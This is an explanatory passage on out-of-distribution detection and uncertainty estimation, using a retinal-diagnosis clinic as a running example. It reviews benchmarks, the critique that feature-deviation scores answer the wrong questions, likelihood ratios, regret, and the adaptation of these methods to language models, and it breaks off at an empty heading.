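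An alarm on a batch calls for a different response, because the cause is probably a change in equipment, procedure or patients. The clinic should find the change and label a sample of the new photographs to see whether the diagnoses are still accurate. Recalibrating the detector by adding the new photographs to the calibration set brings the false-alarm rate back to 5%, but it does not improve the classifier. In Tang's data, the AUROC for haemorrhage was 0.569 on Nikon photographs, and recalibration would have made the warnings rarer without changing that figure.

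### Designing a fair test

A test should resemble the intended use. If the clinic wants to find new diseases, it can remove one known disease from training, treat it as OOD and repeat this for each disease in turn. If it wants to catch wrong diagnoses, it needs correctly labelled photographs from other cameras or clinics, and it should count an alarm as right only if the diagnosis was wrong. It should report results separately for new classes and new cameras, and for near and far OOD inputs, because an average AUROC of 0.80 could come from 0.99 on dogs and 0.61 on a tenth disease.

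The OOD examples used in the final test must not influence any earlier choice, including the layer, the number of neighbours and the amount of shrinkage. A clinic that needs OOD examples to tune these settings should use one set of diseases or cameras for tuning and another for testing. All photographs of a patient should also stay on the same side of every split. Otherwise, the test photographs will look more familiar to the detector than photographs of new patients would.

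AUROC summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds, but the clinic will use only one. The table shows what different AUROCs mean in practice if both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The last column assumes that 1% of photographs are OOD and that the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | False alarms at 95% detection | Share of alarms that are right |
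|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.92 | 63% | 37% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | 16% |

Real scores can perform better or worse than these curves, so a report should give both the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. The meaning of such a rate depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Many papers choose in-distribution inputs, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. This equals 100% minus the value in the table's second column.

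A test that leaves out misclassified in-distribution images can overstate how well a detector would work in a clinic. Krumpl and colleagues found that some scores separate OOD images from correctly classified images much better than from misclassified ones. The OOD images also need checking, because some older test sets contain objects that belong to the training classes, and a detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong.

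### Silent failures in lung scans

*Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (Gonzalez, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that these tests are valuable and that setting a threshold is difficult with little data. It examines a network that outlines Covid-19 lesions in CT scans. The network was trained on scans from several institutions but performed considerably worse on three other collections, and an inexperienced radiologist might not notice the errors.

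Gonzalez and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the network's internal features, computed the Mahalanobis distance for each patch of a scan and averaged the distances over the scan. This required no change to the trained network. The table compares the method with dropout sampling on 35 test scans from the original collection and 120 from the other collections. The counts were calculated from the error rates reported in the paper. The last column gives the average Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and the expert's and is 1 for a perfect match.

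| Method | False alarms | Missed OOD scans | Dice coefficient of accepted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 4 of 35 | 6 of 120 | 0.744 |
| Dropout sampling | 6 of 35 | 22 of 120 | 0.614 |

The Mahalanobis detector accepted six OOD scans, all with a Dice coefficient above 0.6, so none of them was badly outlined. It also flagged some OOD scans that the network had outlined well. These are false alarms if the aim is to find bad outlines, but not if it is to find scans from another source.

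The threshold was meant to accept 95% of in-distribution scans, but the validation set used to choose it had only four. Accepting at least 95% of four scans means accepting all of them, so the threshold was the highest of the four scores. If the scans are exchangeable, a new in-distribution scan has a one in five chance of scoring above that threshold. The detector rejected 4 of 35 in-distribution scans (11%), which is below that rate but more than twice the 5% target. The ranking of the two methods is more trustworthy than the exact threshold.

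### A benchmark of uncertainty methods

Newer benchmarks use far more images and methods. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for uncertainty estimation and uses it to compare 23 methods. One test uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The near OOD sets are SSB-hard, which contains classes easily confused with ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose makers inspected every image to make sure it showed no ImageNet class. The far OOD sets are iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and Textures. Another test uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the mean AUROC over three runs for some of the methods.

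| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
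| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |

The two credal methods did best, but on ImageNet their advantage over the ordinary classifier was at most 0.05. These methods represent a prediction as a set of probability distributions and measure ignorance by the set's size or spread. Temperature scaling, which only divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, improved near OOD detection slightly more than an ensemble did.

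DDU, which fits a Gaussian to each class's features, beat the ordinary classifier on both CIFAR-10 tests. On ImageNet it was slightly better on far OOD images and much worse on near ones. A likely reason is that ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, too few to determine a separate covariance matrix for each class over a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. Feature collapse may also have hidden the differences between similar classes. The benchmark did not test these two explanations separately.

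The best method also depended on the task. When Hofman and colleagues withheld the most uncertain ImageNet predictions and measured how accurate the rest were, the ordinary classifier did better than the Laplace approximation, scoring 0.927 against 0.916, but it was worse at detecting OOD images. A clinic that wants to catch wrong diagnoses should not choose a method by its OOD results.

The benchmark includes no Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector, so DDU's poor near OOD result does not show that feature distances in general fail on ImageNet. Its OOD sets contain new classes, so it does not test known classes photographed with a different camera. Even the detector with the best near OOD result on ImageNet, 0.806, would catch only about a third of the near OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, if the scores for in-distribution and OOD images followed bell curves of equal width.

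### Neural collapse and the choice of detector

DDU's results differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which raises the question of whether a property of the trained network could predict which detector will work. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) examines neural collapse as a candidate. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in a classifier's training. The features of each class contract towards their class mean, and the class means move to equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them (about 97° for nine classes). The last layer's weights line up with the class means, so the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

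Neural collapse differs from feature collapse because it describes only how a network arranges the training classes. A network can show neural collapse and still place unfamiliar inputs far from every class. But neural collapse can contribute to feature collapse if the network also pulls unfamiliar inputs towards a class mean.

One measure of neural collapse compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

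$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the plus sign denotes an inverse restricted to the directions in which the means differ. In the earlier example with class means at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the variance along the first direction is 4 within classes and 25 between them. The measure is therefore $\tfrac12\times 4/25=0.08$. If training reduced the variance within classes to 0.04, it would fall to 0.0008, which indicates stronger collapse.

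Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 scores on classifiers trained on four small image datasets. They grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. They measured performance with AUGRC, which reflects how often a detector accepts an input it should have rejected, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

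For VGG-13, a convolutional network, scores computed from the classifier's raw outputs worked best on near OOD images. Scores based on feature geometry, such as angles to class means and distances to decision boundaries, worked best on far ones. For a vision transformer, the best scores on mid and far OOD images mostly measured how much of the feature vector lay outside the main subspace, as ViM does. For both networks, scores computed from the predicted probabilities were best at finding misclassified in-distribution images.

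Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors. The correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.68 across the four groups of networks. This correlation does not establish that collapse causes the ranking, because the training dataset and method can affect both.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also built a model that shortlists detectors based on the collapse measurements. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks, without using the ResNet-18 OOD results to make the shortlists. They measured regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist and the best detector overall. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist reduced average regret from 2.07 to 1.02 on near OOD images, from 3.52 to 1.18 on mid OOD images and from 2.40 to 0.39 on far OOD images.

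The comparison favours the shortlist, which contained four to seven detectors on average, because regret is measured only for the best of them. Identifying that detector would require OOD data. A fixed list of about five good detectors would be a fairer baseline than a single detector. The model also needs the severity of the shift as an input, and a clinic rarely knows the severity in advance. The measurements may help narrow down the candidates, but the clinic would still have to test them.

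### Unfamiliar movements in brain signals

All the benchmarks above use images. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues tested detectors on brain–computer interfaces in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026). These interfaces identify a movement from electrical signals recorded on the scalp. Users imagine the movement in two of the three datasets and carry it out in the third. The device should do nothing if a user does something that the classifier never learned.

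Each dataset has four classes, such as left hand, right hand, feet and rest. For each person, the researchers trained a classifier on three classes and treated the fourth as OOD, repeating this with each class as the OOD one. The table shows the median AUROC, with the number of people in each dataset in brackets.

| Method | BNCI2014 (9) | Schirrmeister2017 (12) | Stieger2021 (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
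| Highest probability | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

Dropout sampling performed best overall, but its highest median, 0.737, is far below typical results on images. Methods that use feature distance or density were often no better than chance. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since the two smaller datasets left only about 100 training examples per class and person. But DDU also failed on the largest dataset, which had more than three times as many examples per class and person.

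Mulder and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to noise in the signals. For many people, the classifier was more uncertain about familiar movements than about the unfamiliar one. Detection was better for people whose familiar movements the classifier could tell apart well. On the largest dataset, the rank correlation between classification performance and detection performance was 0.83 for dropout sampling, but there was no such correlation for DDU.

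Detection also depended on which movement was left out. On the largest dataset, rest and moving both hands were easier to detect as unfamiliar than moving only the left or right hand. A single average across movements would not have shown this difference, and a device maker might care most about the hardest case.

The nearest-neighbour method and DUQ needed OOD examples for tuning. Mulder and colleagues chose their settings on the first person in each dataset and excluded that person from the results, which prevents tuning on the test subjects. However, they chose separate settings for each omitted movement, so both methods were tuned on examples of the same class they later had to detect in other people. Dropout sampling did better than both methods without being tuned on OOD examples.

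## When feature deviation gives the wrong answer

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which extends their conference paper *Position* (2025), argues that researchers cannot fix poor results like the one on brain signals by looking for a better score, as they usually do. A feature score measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, and an uncertainty score measures whether the classifier is uncertain which of its known labels applies. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution, and a network that has only learned to separate the known classes may lack the information needed to determine this.

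### Features that overlap

In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three classes from CIFAR-10: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it images of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. This is feature collapse, and it happens here because anything that distinguishes a cat from an aeroplane or a truck is probably present in a dog too.

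A network with three classes is a weak test, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate in-distribution from OOD features using examples of both. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle's AUROC on held-out images estimates the best result that any feature score could achieve. On the harder datasets, the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 "irreducible error".

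That name is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a distance score catches. In the earlier example with classes at −10 and 10 and an unfamiliar input at 0, the distance to the nearest class mean detects the input. A linear score ranks one class above such inputs and the other below them, so its AUROC is 0.5. A linear classifier is much more powerful with hundreds of features, but its AUROC is still only an estimate of the limit.

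### Distances diluted by irrelevant directions

Variation along irrelevant directions can also hide a difference that the features do contain, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation. If unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data by five standard deviations along only one of 768 independent directions, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.67. Using 32 directions, including the relevant one, would raise it to about 0.95.

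To measure this effect, Li and colleagues computed the principal directions of the in-distribution and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle, so most of the avoidable error on those models came from irrelevant directions.

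A clinic can't copy this procedure, because it uses the OOD images both to find the directions and to decide how many to keep. Directions that help with one shift can also hurt with another. For a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes, made detection of textures and of plants and animals significantly worse. Similarly, the directions that help detect a new retinal lesion may be useless for detecting a new camera.

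The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to identify the useful directions from in-distribution data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but for the vision transformers they made almost no difference or made detection worse.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The near OOD images were faces of drawings, dolls and animals. A logistic regression trained to separate these from the ordinary photographs reached an AUROC of 0.983, but fourteen uncertainty methods built on the same features reached only 0.480 to 0.675. Part of the regression's success came from the source of the images, because it also separated the ordinary photographs from real human faces in the web collection that supplied the near OOD images,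 with an AUROC of 0.936. Both groups of images in an oracle test should therefore come from the same source, or the oracle may learn to recognise the source.

### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on the classifier's predictions can't avoid the overlap problem, because the predictions are computed from the same features. The classifier is also uncertain about many in-distribution ImageNet photographs because they show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were as confident about out-of-distribution pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.

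With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, detectors based on the highest predicted probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

Epistemic uncertainty should avoid the first of these errors, since it excludes ambiguity in the image. Li and colleagues object that it disappears as training data accumulate. With unlimited in-distribution data, only one model remains plausible, so epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, even on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on frozen features, using aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes. As the training set grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary classifier.

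The objection applies more clearly to the size of the uncertainty than to the ranking of inputs. In Bayesian linear regression with a vanishing prior, the epistemic variance is $v=\sigma^2D^2/n$, so a hundred times as much data divides every variance by a hundred and leaves the order unchanged. The experiment instead used the highest probability of the averaged prediction, which depends less on the variance as the variance shrinks. For a raw score of 4, for example, cutting the variance from 20 to 0.2 raises the probability from 0.79 to 0.98, almost what an ordinary classifier would give. A detector that ranks inputs by variance may therefore keep working, but its threshold needs resetting after every retraining.

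### Ensembles that agree too much

Li and colleagues argue that their objection also applies to ensembles, but they don't test one. A short online note by Andreas (2021) gives a different reason to distrust an ensemble's disagreement. Ideally, a classifier would assign equal probabilities to all labels for an unfamiliar input. If every member of an ensemble improved enough to do this, their disagreement would disappear. With nine retinal labels, each member would assign a probability of 1/9 to every label, so the total uncertainty would be at its maximum of 3.17 bits while the mutual information would be 0. Andreas mentions training on OOD examples as one way this could happen, but offers the idea only as a hypothesis, with no experiments.

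Averaging can also reduce disagreement. Suppose small models each give an unfamiliar photograph a glaucoma probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Now suppose each ensemble member averages 16 independent small models. Most members then give probabilities near 0.5, and the mutual information drops to about 0.03 bits, although averaging adds no information about the photograph. If a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, an ensemble of large networks could lose its disagreement in the same way. Where the smaller models are available, comparing them directly avoids this loss.

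Recent results show that disagreement remains useful in at least some networks. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the mutual information of ensembles. This measure detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.860 and house numbers with 0.872, compared with 0.829 and 0.835 for dropout sampling. In the benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues, a five-member ensemble had the highest AUROC on near OOD images, 0.902. These networks are small by current standards, so the results do not settle whether disagreement remains useful in much larger ones.

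### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

If the network lacks information about unfamiliar inputs, outlier exposure can supply some. This method adds outlier images to the training data and penalises the classifier unless it gives them equal probabilities for all labels. When Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier images.

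The remedy also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the known classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. A clinic that trained its network this way might detect more new diseases but diagnose known ones less accurately from photographs taken with a new camera.

Another option is to add an "unknown" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but it failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Photographs of dogs would therefore be poor training examples for a clinic that wants its network to recognise an unknown retinal disease.

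### Density models

A generative model learns the distribution of the training inputs, $p(x)$, without using the classifier's labels. An input with low probability density counts as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why even a perfect density model may not be the best detector. In-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

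The true density falls with distance from 0, so inputs at −3 and 3 score as equally unfamiliar, even though the one at 3 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking inputs by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking them by value, from low to high, gives 0.921. A density model with its mean far to the left would produce the same low-to-high ranking, despite fitting the training data terribly.

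Real networks showed the same conflict. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. As they did, the Gaussians described in-distribution images less and less well, but their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also found that, among normalizing flows trained on celebrity photographs, the ones that described those photographs best were not consistently the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

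A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, failed badly at detecting texture images as out-of-distribution but did reasonably well on plants and animals. Although it was trained only on ImageNet, it could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately. Learning to generate a wide range of photographs may teach a model enough about edges and patterns to reconstruct unfamiliar images.

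Density also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure the inputs. Replacing brightness $x$ with $x^2$ divides the density at each point by $2x$, which can change how photographs rank by density even though the photographs are the same. The ratio of two densities at the same point does not depend on this choice, because the factor cancels.

### The likelihood ratio

The best score for separating two known distributions is the likelihood ratio,

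$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{id}}$ are the densities of OOD and in-distribution inputs. Paplhám and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Flagging a group of inputs costs false alarms in proportion to $p_{\mathrm{id}}$ and catches OOD inputs in proportion to $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$. For any tolerated number of false alarms, a detector therefore catches the most by flagging the groups with the highest ratio first.

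Suppose a clinic wants to detect photographs from a new camera, and its photographs fall into three groups.

| Group | Old camera | New camera | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colours, common condition | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Ordinary colours, rare condition | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Washed-out colours | 8% | 78% | 9.75 |

A detector that flags the least common group from the old camera would flag the rare condition, which makes up 2% of the old photographs and only 2% of the new ones. Flagging a random quarter of the washed-out photographs would have the same 2% false alarm rate but catch 19.5% of the new photographs.

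The best score also changes with the OOD distribution. If we were concerned about a new disease instead of a new camera, the washed-out colours might be irrelevant. This explains why the directions that Li and colleagues selected did not transfer between datasets. Anyone who builds a detector without knowing anything about $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$ has to make an assumption about it, and using a distance score in effect means assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread widely across feature space.

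### Regret

The likelihood ratio contains no information about the labels or the classifier's errors. Common measures of epistemic uncertainty instead estimate the regret, the part of the expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Let $T(x)$ be the expected loss of the classifier's prediction and $A(x)$ that of the best possible prediction. The regret is

$$E(x)=T(x)-A(x).$$

Regret depends on which errors matter to the user. Suppose that 90% of photographs like a given one show glaucoma, but the classifier gives glaucoma a probability of 0.55. In a similar example, Paplhám and colleagues calculate a regret of 0.29 nats under logarithmic loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If only the chosen label counts, the regret is zero, because a perfect predictor would also choose glaucoma.

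For a Bayesian model, the mutual information equals the regret under logarithmic loss, averaged over the plausible models. The epistemic variance $v(\phi)$ in linear regression is likewise the average regret under squared loss. Neither score directly estimates where an input came from. The likelihood ratio can be high when there is no regret, as with a photograph from a new camera that the classifier diagnoses perfectly. It can also be low when regret is high, as can happen with a rare but familiar condition. For a photograph of a dog, regret has no clear meaning unless "none of these" is an allowed answer.

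Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional regression problem in which they know the true function, the noise and the density of the training inputs. On the left, the function oscillates quickly with little noise. Around 0.4, they reduced the training density to 2% of its usual value. On the right, the function changes slowly with a lot of noise. They fitted a model to 50 training points, computed the best score for each task exactly and selected the 20% of inputs with the highest scores.

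The regret was highest where the model's curve was wrong, and the OOD score was highest where training data were sparse. These two sets of inputs overlapped, but at most about half of either set was in the other. The total error, which includes noise, was highest on the right, and at most 2% of the inputs it selected were also selected by the OOD score. Paplhám and colleagues designed the problem to keep these regions apart, so it proves that the best scores can differ but doesn't show how often they do in practice.

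### Different winners for different tasks

For real images, Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 40 of 50 people call an image a cat, its reference probability for "cat" is 0.8. They calculated the regret of each prediction from these probabilities. They then ranked fourteen methods by how well each method's epistemic scores ordered the images by regret, and separately by how well the same scores detected OOD images. The table shows six of the methods. In the regret column, 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one.

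| Method | Near OOD AUROC (rank) | Regret ordering (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.153 (1) |
| Dropout sampling (half the units off) | 0.837 (7) | 0.557 (12) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.370 (3) |

SWAG collects snapshots of the weights late in training and samples new weights around them. It was far better than the ensemble at ordering images by regret and far worse at detecting OOD images. Overall, the rankings on the two tasks were nearly unrelated rather than reversed. Their rank correlation was 0.18 for near OOD images and 0.04 for far ones, and one method came last on both tasks.

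With only fourteen methods, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.28, so a moderate relationship is still possible. On the face photographs, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. The correlation on CIFAR-10H also varied with the measure of error, reaching 0.53 when only the chosen label counted.

A classifier can order images well by regret and still be inaccurate. The evidential network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each label, ordered the images best, but its average regret on the images it accepted was the highest of the fourteen methods. A clinic should therefore compare methods by the number of errors that remain as well as by the quality of the ordering.

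The choice also matters when a clinic decides which photographs to refer to a specialist. Paplhám and colleagues compare two images under logarithmic loss. The first is ambiguous, and the classifier correctly predicts 50–50, so its total error is 0.69 nats and its regret is 0. The second has a certain label, but the classifier gives that label a probability of only 0.55, so its total error and regret are both 0.60 nats. A clinic that ranks images by total error would refer the first image before the second, and ranking by regret would reverse the order. If the specialist has the same photograph and no further tests, only referring the second image is likely to help.

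Flagged photographs can be worth labelling for the next training set, but those with the highest scores are not necessarily the most useful. When Paplhám and colleagues selected images by their true regret, with one label per image, accuracy was typically about 4% lower than with random selection. An image on which the classifier errs badly may be so unusual that training on its label does little to improve predictions for other images.

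Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier similarly found that the best measure of disagreement depends on the task. Suppose two models give glaucoma probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Their mutual information is 0.09 bits, but a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely label is 0, because both models give glaucoma the higher probability. Mutual information was better at detecting OOD images in every comparison on CIFAR-10. When an ensemble was used to detect CIFAR-100 images, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.762 for the label-based measure. The label-based measure was better at choosing new training examples, where differences that don't affect the label matter less.

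### False alarms on under-represented patients

Suppose 4% of a clinic's patients have a pigmented retina, which appears in few of the training photographs. The background of their photographs produces unusual features, but their lesions look the same as in other patients, and the classifier diagnoses these patients correctly. The detector could flag half of them and still meet an overall false-alarm target of 5%.

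A more detailed density model can make such errors worse. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed would typically treat any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. This distinction is harmful if the purpose is to detect other animals. A retinal detector should likewise ignore differences between patients that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the training features alone are not enough to identify those differences.

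The clinic can recognise these false alarms because they concentrate in one group of patients and the classifier diagnoses the flagged patients as accurately as the others. Adding photographs from that group to the detector's reference set then removes most of the alarms, without retraining the classifier. The clinic has to check the diagnoses first, because if they are less accurate for the flagged patients, the alarms are useful and the classifier needs more training data from that group.

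### Silence on a new disease

The opposite error occurs when a tenth disease activates the same features as glaucoma. The detector raises no alarm and the classifier confidently diagnoses glaucoma. Deliberately crafted inputs can also have ordinary features.

When the detector fails to flag photographs affected by a shift, the clinic has to look for other signs. The share of glaucoma diagnoses might rise from 6% to 9% while the alarm rate stays at 5%. Specialists might overturn more of the accepted diagnoses, or a second network with different features might flag photographs that the first accepts. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a change in the mix of patients could also cause a rise in glaucoma diagnoses. Specialists therefore need to review a random sample of accepted photographs, with extra ones from any diagnosis that has become more common.

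A planned test can show whether the features lack information or the distance is poorly chosen. The clinic removes one known disease from training, as in an ordinary detection test, and also trains a linear classifier to separate that disease's features from those of the other classes.

| Linear classifier | Distance score | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AUROC | Low AUROC | The features lack the difference | An earlier layer or a pretrained network |
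| High AUROC | Low AUROC | Irrelevant directions dilute the distance | Separate scores for several layers, or a classifier trained for this kind of input |
| High AUROC | High AUROC | Neither failure for this disease | The same test with another disease |

The linear classifier must be tested on patients it has not seen, because with 512 features and a few hundred photographs it could separate almost any two groups in its own training data. A low AUROC suggests but does not prove that information is missing, since the difference may be nonlinear.

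### Testing the replies

One reply to Li and colleagues is that feature deviation works well for far OOD inputs, but this holds only for the particular kinds of input that someone has tested. In the face network, the length of the feature vector alone separated ordinary faces from general ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.903, and from photographs of places with 0.917. Its AUROC was only 0.538 on the drawings, dolls and animals. Wang, Lin and colleagues' retinal system also did well on far OOD inputs, flagging 96% of everyday photographs. But an input that looks far OOD to a person may not be far OOD in a network's feature space, as the striped textures show, so one success with dogs does not guarantee success with blank images or test patterns.

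Another reply is that networks pretrained on larger and more varied datasets preserve more differences. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. With the highest predicted probability as the score, a ResNet-50 missed 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images, while ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, missed 56.2%. On plants and animals, the figure fell from 70.3% to 44.8%. However, the oracle's AUROC for the larger network was still below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, and none of the six practical scores they tried matched the oracle.

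Pretraining may also improve detection partly because the network has already seen the test classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and detection improved sharply in networks pretrained on that collection, even though their accuracy hardly changed. Such exposure can still be useful. A hospital would benefit from a network pretrained on many retinal diseases, even if the hospital's classifier recognises only nine.

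Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier accept part of the criticism, citing Li and colleagues as a reason not to treat mutual information as the best OOD score in every setting, since its advantage may depend on the kind of shift. Paplhám and colleagues draw a less sweeping conclusion from the criticism. They ask researchers to state which decision a score should support, and this allows for a score that is poor at identifying an input's origin but good at preventing errors.

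Some missed OOD inputs do no harm because the model still handles them well. The lung-scan detector of Gonzalez and colleagues accepted six scans from other sources, but the network outlined the lesions in all six reasonably well. Accepting them would count as six failures in a test of OOD detection, but possibly none in a test of how many errors the detector prevents.

But this defence requires evidence from shifted data. The regret results on CIFAR-10H come from ordinary test images, so they do not show which methods would catch errors after a shift. A clinic that relies on this defence has to count how many wrong diagnoses, and how many correct ones, its detector withholds after a shift.

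## Applying feature deviation to language models

A clinic that has its model's training photographs can measure how far a new photograph lies from them, but people who use a large language model rarely have its training text. Developers often keep that text secret. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) note in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that even with access, computing statistics over all of it would take too much computation to be practical, while a small sample could give a biased estimate. Xu and Ding (2024) write in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the usual division into training and test data may not apply when people use a pretrained model without training it further.

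"In-distribution" therefore needs a different definition. In practice, researchers choose a reference set of texts that represent the intended use and measure deviation from it.

An input's distance from the reference set shows that it departs from the language model's intended use. This distance is evidence of epistemic uncertainty only if the model has also learned less about such inputs. For example, suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise discharge letters and takes 10,000 past letters as the reference set. A cake recipe lies far from those letters, but the model was probably trained on many recipes and may summarise this one well.

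### Layers, tokens and averages

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a feature vector for every token at every layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 features per vector, a prompt of 500 tokens produces 16,000 vectors, or about 65.5 million numbers. A detector has to reduce these numbers to a form it can compare with the reference set.

As with images, the choice of layer needs testing. The model predicts the next token from the last layer, so its features may contain more information about that token than about the topic. Earlier layers may represent the topic better.

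In most current language models, a token's features depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of the prompt has features that can reflect the whole prompt. But those features also depend on how the prompt ends, so adding a question mark to the same request may change them.

Mean pooling, which averages the vectors over all tokens, makes the result less dependent on any one token, but it can hide a short unusual passage. If 10 of 500 tokens each deviate by 50 units in the same direction, the average moves by only 1 unit. Scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score avoids this, although longer texts then tend to get higher scores by chance.

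Averages over tokens also vary more in short texts. If the tokens varied independently with a variance of 1 along some direction, the average of 1,000 tokens would have a variance of 0.001 and the average of 10 tokens a variance of 0.1. If the reference set were made up of 1,000-token letters, a ten-token note would have a squared deviation about 100 times that of a typical letter, even if every word in the note were typical. Tokens in a real text are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but the reference texts should still be about as long as the inputs.

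### Withholding summaries and translations

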